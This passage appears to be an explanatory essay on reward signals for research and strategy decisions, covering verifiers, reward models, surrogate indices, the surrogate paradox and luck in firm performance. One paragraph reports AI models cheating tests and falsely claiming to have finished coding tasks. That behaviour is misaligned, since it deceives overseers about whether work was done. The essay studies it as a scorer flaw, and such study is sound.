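# Reward signals for scientific and strategic judgment when outcomes are late and confounded

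## What a reward signal needs, and which judgments lack one

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its answers. A person or a program gives each answer a number, called the reward signal, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. When people use this kind of score only to measure a system, it is called an evaluation signal.

A reward signal needs a scorer. Supplying one is fairly easy for code and mathematics, since a program can run the code or compare the answer with a known one. It is much harder for the choice of a research direction or a company's strategy, because the result arrives years later and depends on many other decisions and on luck, and experts disagree about whether the choice was good. Researchers have proposed many proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the outcome people care about, such as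 early indicators, expert preferences, citation counts, forecasts and simulated businesses. Judging any of them requires some understanding of what the training procedure does with a score.

### From score to behaviour

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. So it usually gives eight different answers when asked the same question eight times, and reinforcement learning makes use of this variation.

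Suppose the question asks for a short program. The model writes eight attempts, of which two work and six do not. The working attempts score 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Each working attempt lies 0.75 above the average and each broken one 0.25 below it. The procedure then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its probabilities. It pushes the working attempts up and the broken ones down, each in proportion to its distance from the average. A common form of the update is

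$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{8} (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_i$ an attempt, $r_i$ its score, $\bar r$ the average score, and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that attempt. Then comes the next question, and many thousands after it.

This update doesn't account for why an attempt worked. If all eight attempts get the same score, every distance is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If some scores are due to luck, the update reinforces lucky attempts along with good ones, though these errors tend to cancel out over enough questions. A consistent bias in the scorer is worse because the model learns it and more data does not remove it.

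### Tests, answer keys and reward models

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. Unit tests and answer keys in mathematics are the standard sources of verifiable rewards, which are rewards computed by a reliable check. They work well because somebody does the hard part in advance. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, describes this as front-loading: reading code for errors is tedious, but anyone with good test cases can quickly check any number of solutions. The check then gives the same verdict every time and takes almost no effort to repeat.

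The essay goes on to propose a "verifier's law", on which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five properties that make a task trainable:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the score ranks solutions by degree, where a bare pass or fail would not.

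As evidence, the essay cites the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years. Most are easy to check, and AI systems have solved most of them. This evidence is partly circular because, as the essay also notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. But a broader survey supports the same conclusion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement and ranks the scoring signals by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first, then tests and other feedback from running code, then learned judges, and last a model's own confidence. The strongest demonstrated improvements used signals near the top of that ranking. The survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, which seems right.

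When no program can check an answer, people can judge it, but they are far too slow to score every attempt in a training run. Engineers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. Usually, a person picks the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. If the scores differ by $d$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, so a gap of 0 means 50% and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The reward model then scores new answers without human help, and its score serves as the reward. Engineers can also train a reward model on recorded outcomes, such as whether reviewers accepted a paper. A reward model can average out individual judges' whims, but it will learn any mistake the judges share.

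### Four requirements

For the purposes of scientific and strategic judgment, a usable signal has to meet four requirements: speed, responsiveness, agreement and resistance to gaming.

The first requirement is speed, because the loop above needs many rewards. The verifier's-law essay gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. Such a signal may be sound, but it arrives too slowly for a trainer to take thousands of steps with it.

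A score must also depend more on the decision than on other factors. A unit test's result depends almost entirely on the code, whereas a company's profit depends not only on its strategy but also on its rivals, interest rates and who ran the sales department that year.

A reward signal needs competent judges to agree. If two of them read the same answer and reach opposite conclusions, the training score depends partly on which one the trainer happened to ask. Agreement is not sufficient, though, because judges can agree and still be wrong.

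A reward signal also needs to resist gaming, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that exploit flaws in the scorer. Even unit tests have such flaws. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own reports on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These rates overstate what happens in ordinary work, where tasks can usually be passed honestly, but they show that a model will sometimes try to pass the check without doing the task. The verifier's-law essay doesn't list resistance to gaming separately among its five properties. The nearest is a close match between verdict and quality, but a match that holds before training may not hold afterward.

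These requirements conflict. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback, and illustrates it with three ways to train an economically productive AI system. A trainer could reward the system for the value of a virtual trading wallet, a real one, or a whole company. Each successive option brings the score closer to what the trainer wants but increases the financial and legal risk. One might add that the feedback also becomes slower and harder to interpret, since a company's valuation changes slowly and for many reasons.

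### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and taste

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from the AI researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

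A fuzzy task can still have a good reward signal. People label pictures of buses very well, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. A good signal is harder to get for what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. A scorer built from the expert opinion of 1880 would have rewarded research on the aether. Later experiments corrected the error, but that took decades. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research among these tasks, because it requires judging whether individual directions are worth pursuing and whether the whole collection is broad enough.

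Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at open-ended choices of this kind, both small and large. Tactical taste is skill at choosing the next step, such as which experiment to run or which odd result to chase. Feedback on such a step can arrive within hours or days. Strategic taste is skill at choosing the problem, and it can take years to learn whether the choice was good. Much of the confusion over whether AI systems "have research taste" comes from people treating evidence about choosing next steps as evidence about choosing problems.

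Organisations and states face the same difficulty on a larger scale. A strategic decision, such as a firm's entry into a new market or a government's commitment to one source of energy, sets a long-term course that shapes many later choices. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) define the business version as choosing among long-term courses of action that can determine a firm's performance. They list delayed and noisy feedback among the reasons managers find it hard.

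### Project A or project B

A research director has money for one of two projects, A or B. An AI system reads both proposals and recommends A. The director funds A, and its result is known five years later. What score should the recommendation get?

The example fails badly on speed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and advice it gave that week on a five-year project would still have no score. By the time a score arrived, nobody would still be training that model.

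Responsiveness is also missing, because whether A succeeds depends on the people the director hires, what rival laboratories publish in the meantime, and luck. The training loop compares several answers to the same question, but the director carries out only one of them. Project B never runs, so there is no second score to compare with A's, however much time passes.

Experts would probably disagree about A and B at the start, and the five-year result might not settle their disagreement. A might miss its stated goal but produce an instrument that half the field ends up using. Some judges would call that a success, while others would point out that B might have delivered what it promised.

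Resistance to gaming is the only requirement that the five-year result meets fairly well. If A was meant to produce a drug, fluent writing won't make the drug work. An adviser whose score counts only successes could still learn to recommend the safer project every time. But most attempts to fix the other failures make the signal easier to game. Suppose the director scores the recommendation today by asking a panel whether it convinces them. The score arrives within the hour, but it rewards convincing the panel. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this also means that the surviving errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

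The example is too easy in one respect, because someone has already proposed A and B. Chen and colleagues distinguish between evaluating research directions and generating them. Evaluating a direction means judging whether a candidate is sound and worth funding, and researchers can at least build benchmarks for that. Generating directions means deciding which questions should be candidates at all, and noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering. A better scorer does not help with generating directions, because it takes the question as given.

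### Where current systems stand

The record of AI systems in research fits this pattern fairly closely. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in their judgment about which goals to choose. In one of the company's standing tests, a model has to make training code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

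In a more open project, Anthropic gave Claude agents the AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. The essay concedes that humans are still better at choosing which problems matter for now, but it gives early signs that this may change, including a test of single next steps in real research sessions.

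Newer work suggests that some tactical taste can be scored. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately from the coding. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of eight AI research tasks, and the best human attempt at each task set the baseline. The experts used 2.3 times as much computing time as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach comparable scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). With so few experts per task, the baseline is uncertain and the interval is wide. A more important limitation is that Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problems in advance and designed them for quick feedback and easy verification, so the tasks meet the speed requirement that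 project A fails.

Agents do worse when the work is less well-defined. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test in which a team centred at Princeton University gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' original authors rejected both of the papers the agents wrote. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped those directions on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and had given up their most ambitious targets within the first day. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers.

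There is less evidence about the choice of question itself. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and found that they fell well short of matching what the same research communities published in 2026, though a proposal can be good without matching what a field does next. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked models for study proposals in American politics. AI graders and doctoral students then compared these blind with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. Graders preferred GPT-4's study designs only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design, partly because many of those papers are decades old. The models' questions still mostly lost, but the human graders did not consistently agree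 about which questions were better. Hall and Myers say they cannot tell whether the models lack a sense of what matters or the field has no stable standard for a model to meet.

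## Delay, and early indicators that stand in for late results

The five-year result of project A is hard to game, but waiting for such results can make training impractically slow. If the training procedure updates the adviser once per result and waits for each result before the next recommendation, a thousand updates would take five thousand years.

A large funder can do better by running many projects at once. If it backs 200 a year, then from the sixth year on it collects 200 labels (recorded results of past choices) annually, which is enough to learn something from. But every label concerns a choice made five years earlier. Labels that arrive in October 2026 show which choices were good in October 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Paying students to sort a million documents by hand may have been sensible then and a waste of money now, and a learner trained on the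 old success will pick up an outdated preference.

By then, a newer model has also replaced the adviser. The old records can still train a reward model to score the newer model's answers immediately, but the reward model's predictions will be only as current as those records. Systems that forecast public events have a shorter delay, since many of their questions resolve within months.

### Ideas that waited for their evidence

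In theoretical science, the wait can be far longer than five years. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that checking a theory can take decades or centuries. He is responding to people who expect AI to be unusually good at science because science is checkable. His historical cases come from a conversation he recorded in April 2026 with Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing.

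His longest case is the idea that the Earth goes round the sun, which Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC. If the Earth moves, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but they are so far away that nobody managed to measure the shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, but by Patel's account his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred one, so a scorer that rewarded accuracy in 1550 would have favoured the wrong theory.

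Better measurement made William Prout's largely correct idea look worse. Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Most elements came close, but chlorine was measured at 35.5, and more careful work changed that to 35.46. Prout's followers blamed impurities. They were nearly right, because chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in mass, and no chemical reaction could separate them. About three in four chlorine atoms have a mass near 35 and the rest near 37, which averages roughly 35.5. Scientists took almost a century to understand this, so a score after five years, or even fifty, would have counted against Prout.

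These stories are about ideas that turned out to be right, and persistence looks much less wise when the idea is wrong. Patel also gives a counterexample. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A learner rewarded for that success would have explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way. Astronomers did so, and called the predicted planet Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained the irregularity in 1915.

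Patel concludes that nobody can easily build a training loop for big conceptual breakthroughs. That seems right if the loop has to wait for a decisive test. But astronomers accepted a moving Earth before the decisive test in 1838, so they must have relied on something available earlier. Patel describes it as a mixture of judgment and heuristics that people can't articulate, much less turn into a reward. A reward model might manage without a definition, as with the pictures of buses, but it needs many examples, and there have been few revolutions of this size.

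Ordinary papers are far more numerous, and some also go unrecognized for a long time. Researchers who study publication records call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other papers hardly cite it for years and then suddenly start. *Forsaking your own* (2025) traces the quantitative work to Eugene Garfield, who owned the only citation database of his day, and the name to Anthony van Raan in 2004. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan recalls his earlier finding that the chance of a deep sleeper waking falls rapidly as the sleep lengthens. He also found a continuous range from mild to extreme cases.

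A scorer that dismisses a paper after a long period with few citations will therefore usually be right, but its mistakes may still be serious. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) reports that the citation models of the time could not predict delayed recognition, and that the most extreme cases became exceptionally important in disciplines other than their own. A panel from such a paper's home field would have been poorly placed to predict that. Late recognition doesn't prove that a paper was right, though, because citations measure attention.

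### Predicting the late result from early ones

When an outcome takes a long time to observe, researchers in medicine and economics typically predict it from an early indicator, called a surrogate. For example, tumour size can be a surrogate for survival. One surrogate rarely captures everything that matters, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into a single prediction.

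Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from a new experiment, in which some people receive a treatment and others don't, and only the early results are in. The other consists of older records that contain both early and late results, but need not show who received the treatment. Let $Y$ be the late outcome, $S$ the early indicators and $X$ the background facts from before the treatment, such as past earnings. From the older records, a researcher estimates

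$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\;X=x]$$

which is the average late outcome among people with early results $s$ and background $x$. This is the surrogate index. The researcher then computes it for everyone in the new experiment and uses it in place of the missing late outcome. If the experiment was randomised, the estimated effect is simply the treated group's average index minus the untreated group's.

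Suppose a school authority wants to know whether smaller classes raise the graduation rate. In its experiment, smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with 0.3. Years before the pupils graduate, the authority can estimate that smaller classes raise the graduation rate by $4\times0.5+2\times0.3=2.6$ percentage points.

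The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- Nothing hidden influences both who gets the treatment and how things turn out. Such a factor is called a confounder, and randomising the treatment rules it out here.
- Once the researcher knows $S$ and $X$, knowing who got the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of $Y$. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy. It fails if the treatment affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $S$, or if a hidden factor affects both $S$ and $Y$.
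- The same $S$ and $X$ predict the same $Y$ in the old data and the new. This is comparability.

Researchers cannot use the two datasets to test whether these assumptions hold, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. But using several indicators makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clicks may predict purchases well for informative advertisements but badly for clickbait, which attracts people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website as an indicator would partly distinguish the two kinds of advertisement.

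### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where they already knew the long-term result. In the late 1980s, the research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of Greater Avenues to Independence, a California job-assistance programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

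Athey and colleagues set Riverside's late results aside. They estimated the surrogate index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the programme. Then they tried to recover the 6.4 points from Riverside's early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments. For comparison, they made a naive estimate, which assumes the average effect so far will continue.

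| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index estimate (points) | Naive estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years early. The naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's large early advantage faded. With only one quarter of data, the index did worse than the naive estimate. It was more than 5 points too low, yet its standard error, which measures only sampling noise, was 0.3 points.

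The result is impressive, but the test favoured the method. The late outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, and the first six quarters made up a sixth of that period. Early results in a drug project are not part of the final outcome in this way. Because Athey and colleagues had the full data, they could also check the assumptions directly. At six quarters, surrogacy passed but comparability failed. Employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early results and background, a small but statistically clear gap. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data could only place the effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points, and without comparability, between −7.6 and 19.4. Both ranges include zero, so the data could not show whether the programme helped unless both assumptions were made.

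The programme's sites also show the risk of comparing two options early. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more weight on training. Quick job placement did better at first, but training did relatively better in the longer term. A director who chose between them based on first-year employment would have undervalued training.

### When the indicator improves and the outcome gets worse

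A surrogate can also be misleading about the direction of an effect. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a possible warning of a fatal rhythm disturbance. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals treated these extra beats for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice. It randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so every participant had already improved on the surrogate. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the drugs raised the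 risk of death from disturbed heart rhythm, which they were supposed to prevent, by a factor of 3.6. The same review criticises doctors for later extending the finding to heart conditions that the trial had not covered, which is also a comparability error, though one on the side of caution.

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways this can arise. The treatment may harm the outcome through a route that bypasses the surrogate, a hidden factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, or the people whose surrogate improves may not be the people whose outcome improves.

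The paradox can occur even if the treatment acts only through the surrogate. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, show this with invented figures for a heart-rhythm drug. Imagine 1,000 patients of two kinds:

- For 700 of them, rhythm hardly matters: 98% do well with a bad rhythm and 99% with a good one. The drug gives 679 more of these patients a good rhythm, so about 7 more do well.
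- For the other 300, rhythm is decisive: none do well with a bad rhythm and 98% do well with a good one. The drug leaves 57 fewer of them with a good rhythm, so about 56 fewer do well.

Overall, 622 more patients have a good rhythm and 49 fewer do well. A doctor who could tell the two groups apart would notice the harm, but the drug would look excellent in records that don't distinguish them.

Statisticians have worked out conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of three. The last is the hardest to establish, and requires that treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate level. Checking this directly requires late outcomes for treated patients, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A more practical check is whether, across many past trials, the treatments that improved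 the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Athey and colleagues similarly propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results.

### What online companies have found

Online companies have much of the best evidence on how often early and late results disagree, because they run so many experiments, more than 10,000 a year at several of the largest. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, although companies care about results over a quarter or a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

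Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time, and that the short-run version of the metric they cared about was often hard to improve on with anything more elaborate. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) concludes from tests at Netflix that the gain from faster experiments outweighs the loss of reliability. But two months is not very long, and Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence is scarce.

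In each of the reversals they did find, one option brought an early gain by using up users' patience. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active by most measures after a month and less active after two years. Participants also mentioned games that press players to spend money, which raises revenue until the players leave.

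Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only within one class of experiment. One participant described how a surrogate can stop predicting the late result once a team starts aiming at it. Past tests may show that changes that raise activity at day 7 also raise it at day 60. If the team then sends users a notification every seven days, it will raise activity at day 7 without the change in habits that used to raise it at day 60.

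Some evidence suggests that surrogates can guide a learner as well as measure effects. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate to learn which customers a company should target. It found that training on predicted 18-month revenue detectably beat the company's existing practice, while training directly on revenue from the first months did not. Training on predicted 18-month revenue also gave similar results to training on actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had little statistical power.

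### Early indicators for projects and strategies

As early indicators for Project A, the director could look at whether the first experiment worked, whether another laboratory can repeat it, and whether outsiders have started using the project's data or tools. Early citations are another possible indicator, though they have their own problems. A company with a new strategy could look at orders, repeat purchases and unit costs.

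Besides being faster, these indicators can provide a score for a project that would otherwise not be run. A director who can't run both project A and project B for five years may be able to run each for six months and compare their predicted outcomes.

However, surrogacy is hard to believe for research. Much of a project's value can come from sources nobody thought to list, such as an unplanned instrument. Hidden confounders are also likely. A strong laboratory tends to produce both good pilot results and good final results, so pilot results will predict success in past records. But a team that improves its pilot results by choosing an easier first experiment won't become a stronger laboratory. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such confounding leads to overestimates of the long-term effect. More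 data on each case may not solve the problem. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, estimates from ordinary records sometimes had the wrong sign despite extensive statistical controls.

Comparability may be even weaker. In records from 2021, a working software prototype usually meant that skilled people had spent weeks or months on an idea. A coding agent can now build many prototypes in hours, so a prototype is much weaker evidence of the team's commitment or the idea's prospects. Data is also scarce. Athey and colleagues had data on 13,725 people, whereas a company makes only a few strategic decisions in a decade. Pooling decisions from many companies would give a larger sample, but the cases would be less comparable.

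A particular worry for strategy is that the early result may have the opposite sign from the late one. A company that builds a factory loses money before it earns any, and one that cuts its research budget looks more profitable the next year. The platforms' reassuring record comes mostly from small product changes. Their reversals occurred where a company could gain now at the expense of later results, and strategic decisions often involve that trade-off. Workshop participants also named new products and radical changes as cases where the short-run metric may perform poorly.

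The assumptions behind a surrogate index are more plausible for tactical choices than for strategic ones. Similar experiments recur within a research programme, and a team can often compare a pilot result with the full result a few months later. An index that predicts whether a pilot will hold up at full scale could draw on hundreds of such pairs. There would be few pairs for predicting whether a problem is the right one to work on, and the late results might still be in dispute.

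Even a good surrogate needs occasional long-run checks, and the workshop participants broadly agreed that nobody can validate one without them. A funder could score thousands of recommendations on six-month indicators and follow a few dozen projects for the full five years. Those projects would have to include some that looked bad at six months, because companies tend to stop such experiments early and so have little evidence on whether poor early results predict poor final ones. Even with these checks, if the surrogate stopped working this year, the long-run results might not show it until 2031.

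## Luck and entangled decisions: what an outcome says about a choice

Even if the director could learn project A's five-year result today, the recommendation to fund A would be hard to score. If A succeeded, B might have succeeded too, and if A failed, B might have failed and cost more.

Statisticians define the effect of a decision as the difference between two outcomes. Let $Y(A)$ be the result if the director funds A, and $Y(B)$ the result if she funds B in exactly the same circumstances. The effect of choosing A over B is

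$$\tau = Y(A)-Y(B)$$

The director sees only one of these two numbers. The other is the counterfactual outcome, the result that the rejected choice would have produced. If A earns \$10 million, choosing it was a good decision if B would have earned \$4 million and a bad one if B would have earned \$15 million. She can't find out which it was by auditing A's accounts more carefully.

Researchers therefore usually settle for an average effect. They compare many cases where someone chose an option like A with many where someone chose an option like B. The comparison is fair only if the two groups had the same prospects before the choice.

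### When circumstances pick the project

Imagine that funding conditions are good half the time and bad half the time. In good conditions 60% of projects succeed, and in bad conditions 20% do, whichever project the director runs. But A needs expensive equipment, so she chooses it 80% of the time in good conditions and only 20% of the time in bad ones. Over 1,000 decisions, her records would look like this on average:

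| Conditions | A funded | A succeeded | B funded | B succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| Bad | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

Funding conditions confound the comparison, so A seems to beat B by 24 percentage points even though the choice makes no difference. A reward model trained on the bottom row would learn to favour A.

The remedy is to compare A with B separately in each row, where their success rates are equal. This works if the records state the conditions and the director sometimes chose each project under both conditions. But real directors also respond to unrecorded information, such as a rumour about a rival laboratory or a promising conversation with an applicant. Skilled directors can make the problem worse because they read the circumstances better and match their choices to them more closely.

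### How many decisions it takes to see past luck

Even without a confounder, chance can hide a real difference between two options. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed per option:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true effect divided by the standard deviation of the results. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ (80% power).

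If one option is better than another by 0.1 standard deviations and results follow a bell curve, it beats the other in about 53% of random pairings. Detecting this difference takes about 1,570 decisions per option, or 3,140 in all, so an organisation that makes 20 such decisions a year would need 157 years. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would take only about six years, but most people would notice one that large without statistical analysis.

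Training can combine weak evidence from many questions, so it doesn't need a statistically significant result on every one. Even so, 20 labels a year would be very few.

### Great companies and lucky ones

Using company records as labels for strategic decisions only works if the companies' success was more than luck. Popular business books have used records this way for decades. *In Search of Excellence* and *Good to Great* each pick a group of successful companies and look for what they have in common.

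*Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio*, in Ivey Business Journal, describes a test of that assumption. It ranks companies on US exchanges from 1966 to 2006 by return on assets (profit relative to the assets a company uses), adjusted for industry, year, size and other factors. It then sorts each year's results into tenths and counts how often companies moved between them. A company in the top tenth had a 49% chance of being there again the next year.

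The study used these frequencies to simulate every company's history at random 1,000 times, and counted a real record as exceptional only if the simulations rarely produced one like it. Four years in the top tenth out of ten would be impressive for one company considered alone, but so many companies have ten years of data that more than half of those with such a record would be false positives. Getting that share below 10% required ten top years out of ten. Of 228 companies held up as models in 11 studies of success, only 30 counted as exceptional.

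This does not show that the other 198 were merely lucky, as the article points out. The test may also be too strict, because the die's odds come from real companies' records. If good management keeps companies in the top tenth, it raises the 49%, and its effect becomes part of the test's baseline.

Some sustained high performance reflects skill or lasting advantage. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, used a finer version of the method and found more sustained high performers than chance would produce, though chance alone produces enough to fool many observers. Polson and Scott (2012), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, screened 53,038 companies in 93 countries with a different statistical model. Assuming each year's luck was independent of the last, they found that at most 1,076 companies showed moderately strong evidence of sustained superior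 performance. But luck tends to persist, because a windfall this year can still raise profits three years later. After a rough correction for this, their best estimate was 262 companies, or 0.5%.

In markets where early success makes later success easier, a company with a long run of success can be less likely to have superior capabilities than one with a shorter run, according to *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (2012). For example, a company that gets a lucky first contract can use the money to hire better people and win the next one.

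Passing all these tests shows only that something about a company was unusual, perhaps a patent or a favourable location. The result is weak evidence about any particular decision.

### How much of a company's performance belongs to its chief executive

Management researchers have tried to estimate how much of a company's performance is due to its chief executive. They take yearly returns from many companies, account for the year, the industry and the company, and measure how much of the remaining variation is associated with changes of chief executive. They call this share the CEO effect.

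Fitza (2014), in *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects*, argued that the usual method credits chief executives for results that are due to luck. His critics Quigley and Graffin (2017) report in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* that he first found a CEO effect of 17.7% in real data, then replaced every company's returns with random numbers and ran the same analysis. The CEO effect should have been zero, but it averaged 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

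The method estimates a separate average for each chief executive, which helps explain the 13.3%. An average over a few random numbers is rarely exactly zero, so each extra average fits a little of the noise. Quigley and Graffin's own sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so the method fitted 2,228 averages beyond one per company. Dividing 2,228 by the 20,348 yearly results predicts a false CEO effect of 10.9%, close to the 11.0% they found with random data.

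Quigley and Graffin then used a multilevel model, which allows for how little data there is on each chief executive. It gave a CEO effect of 0.1% in random data and 21.8% in real data, so they seem right that a better method removes this particular error. But luck can last for years, unlike random numbers drawn afresh each year. A new chief executive may inherit a product that sells well for five years, or lawsuits over a predecessor's mistakes. Quigley and Graffin concede that their model attributes such luck to whoever holds the job at the time, though they expect the luck to hide real differences between chief executives as often as it creates false ones.

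Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. Quigley et al. (2021) later wrote of growing evidence that the effect is meaningfully large. Even if the higher estimate is right, a trainer would have difficulty using returns to label a single decision. About half the variation in returns remains unexplained, and the 21.8% covers everything a chief executive did in the job, so the label would have to come from a small part of that share.

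### Luck in scientific careers

Scientists publish more often than companies change strategy, so their careers offer more data on the role of chance. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2016 that a scientist's most-cited paper is about equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. In their model, a paper's citation count is a random draw for that paper multiplied by a factor that stays fixed throughout the scientist's career.

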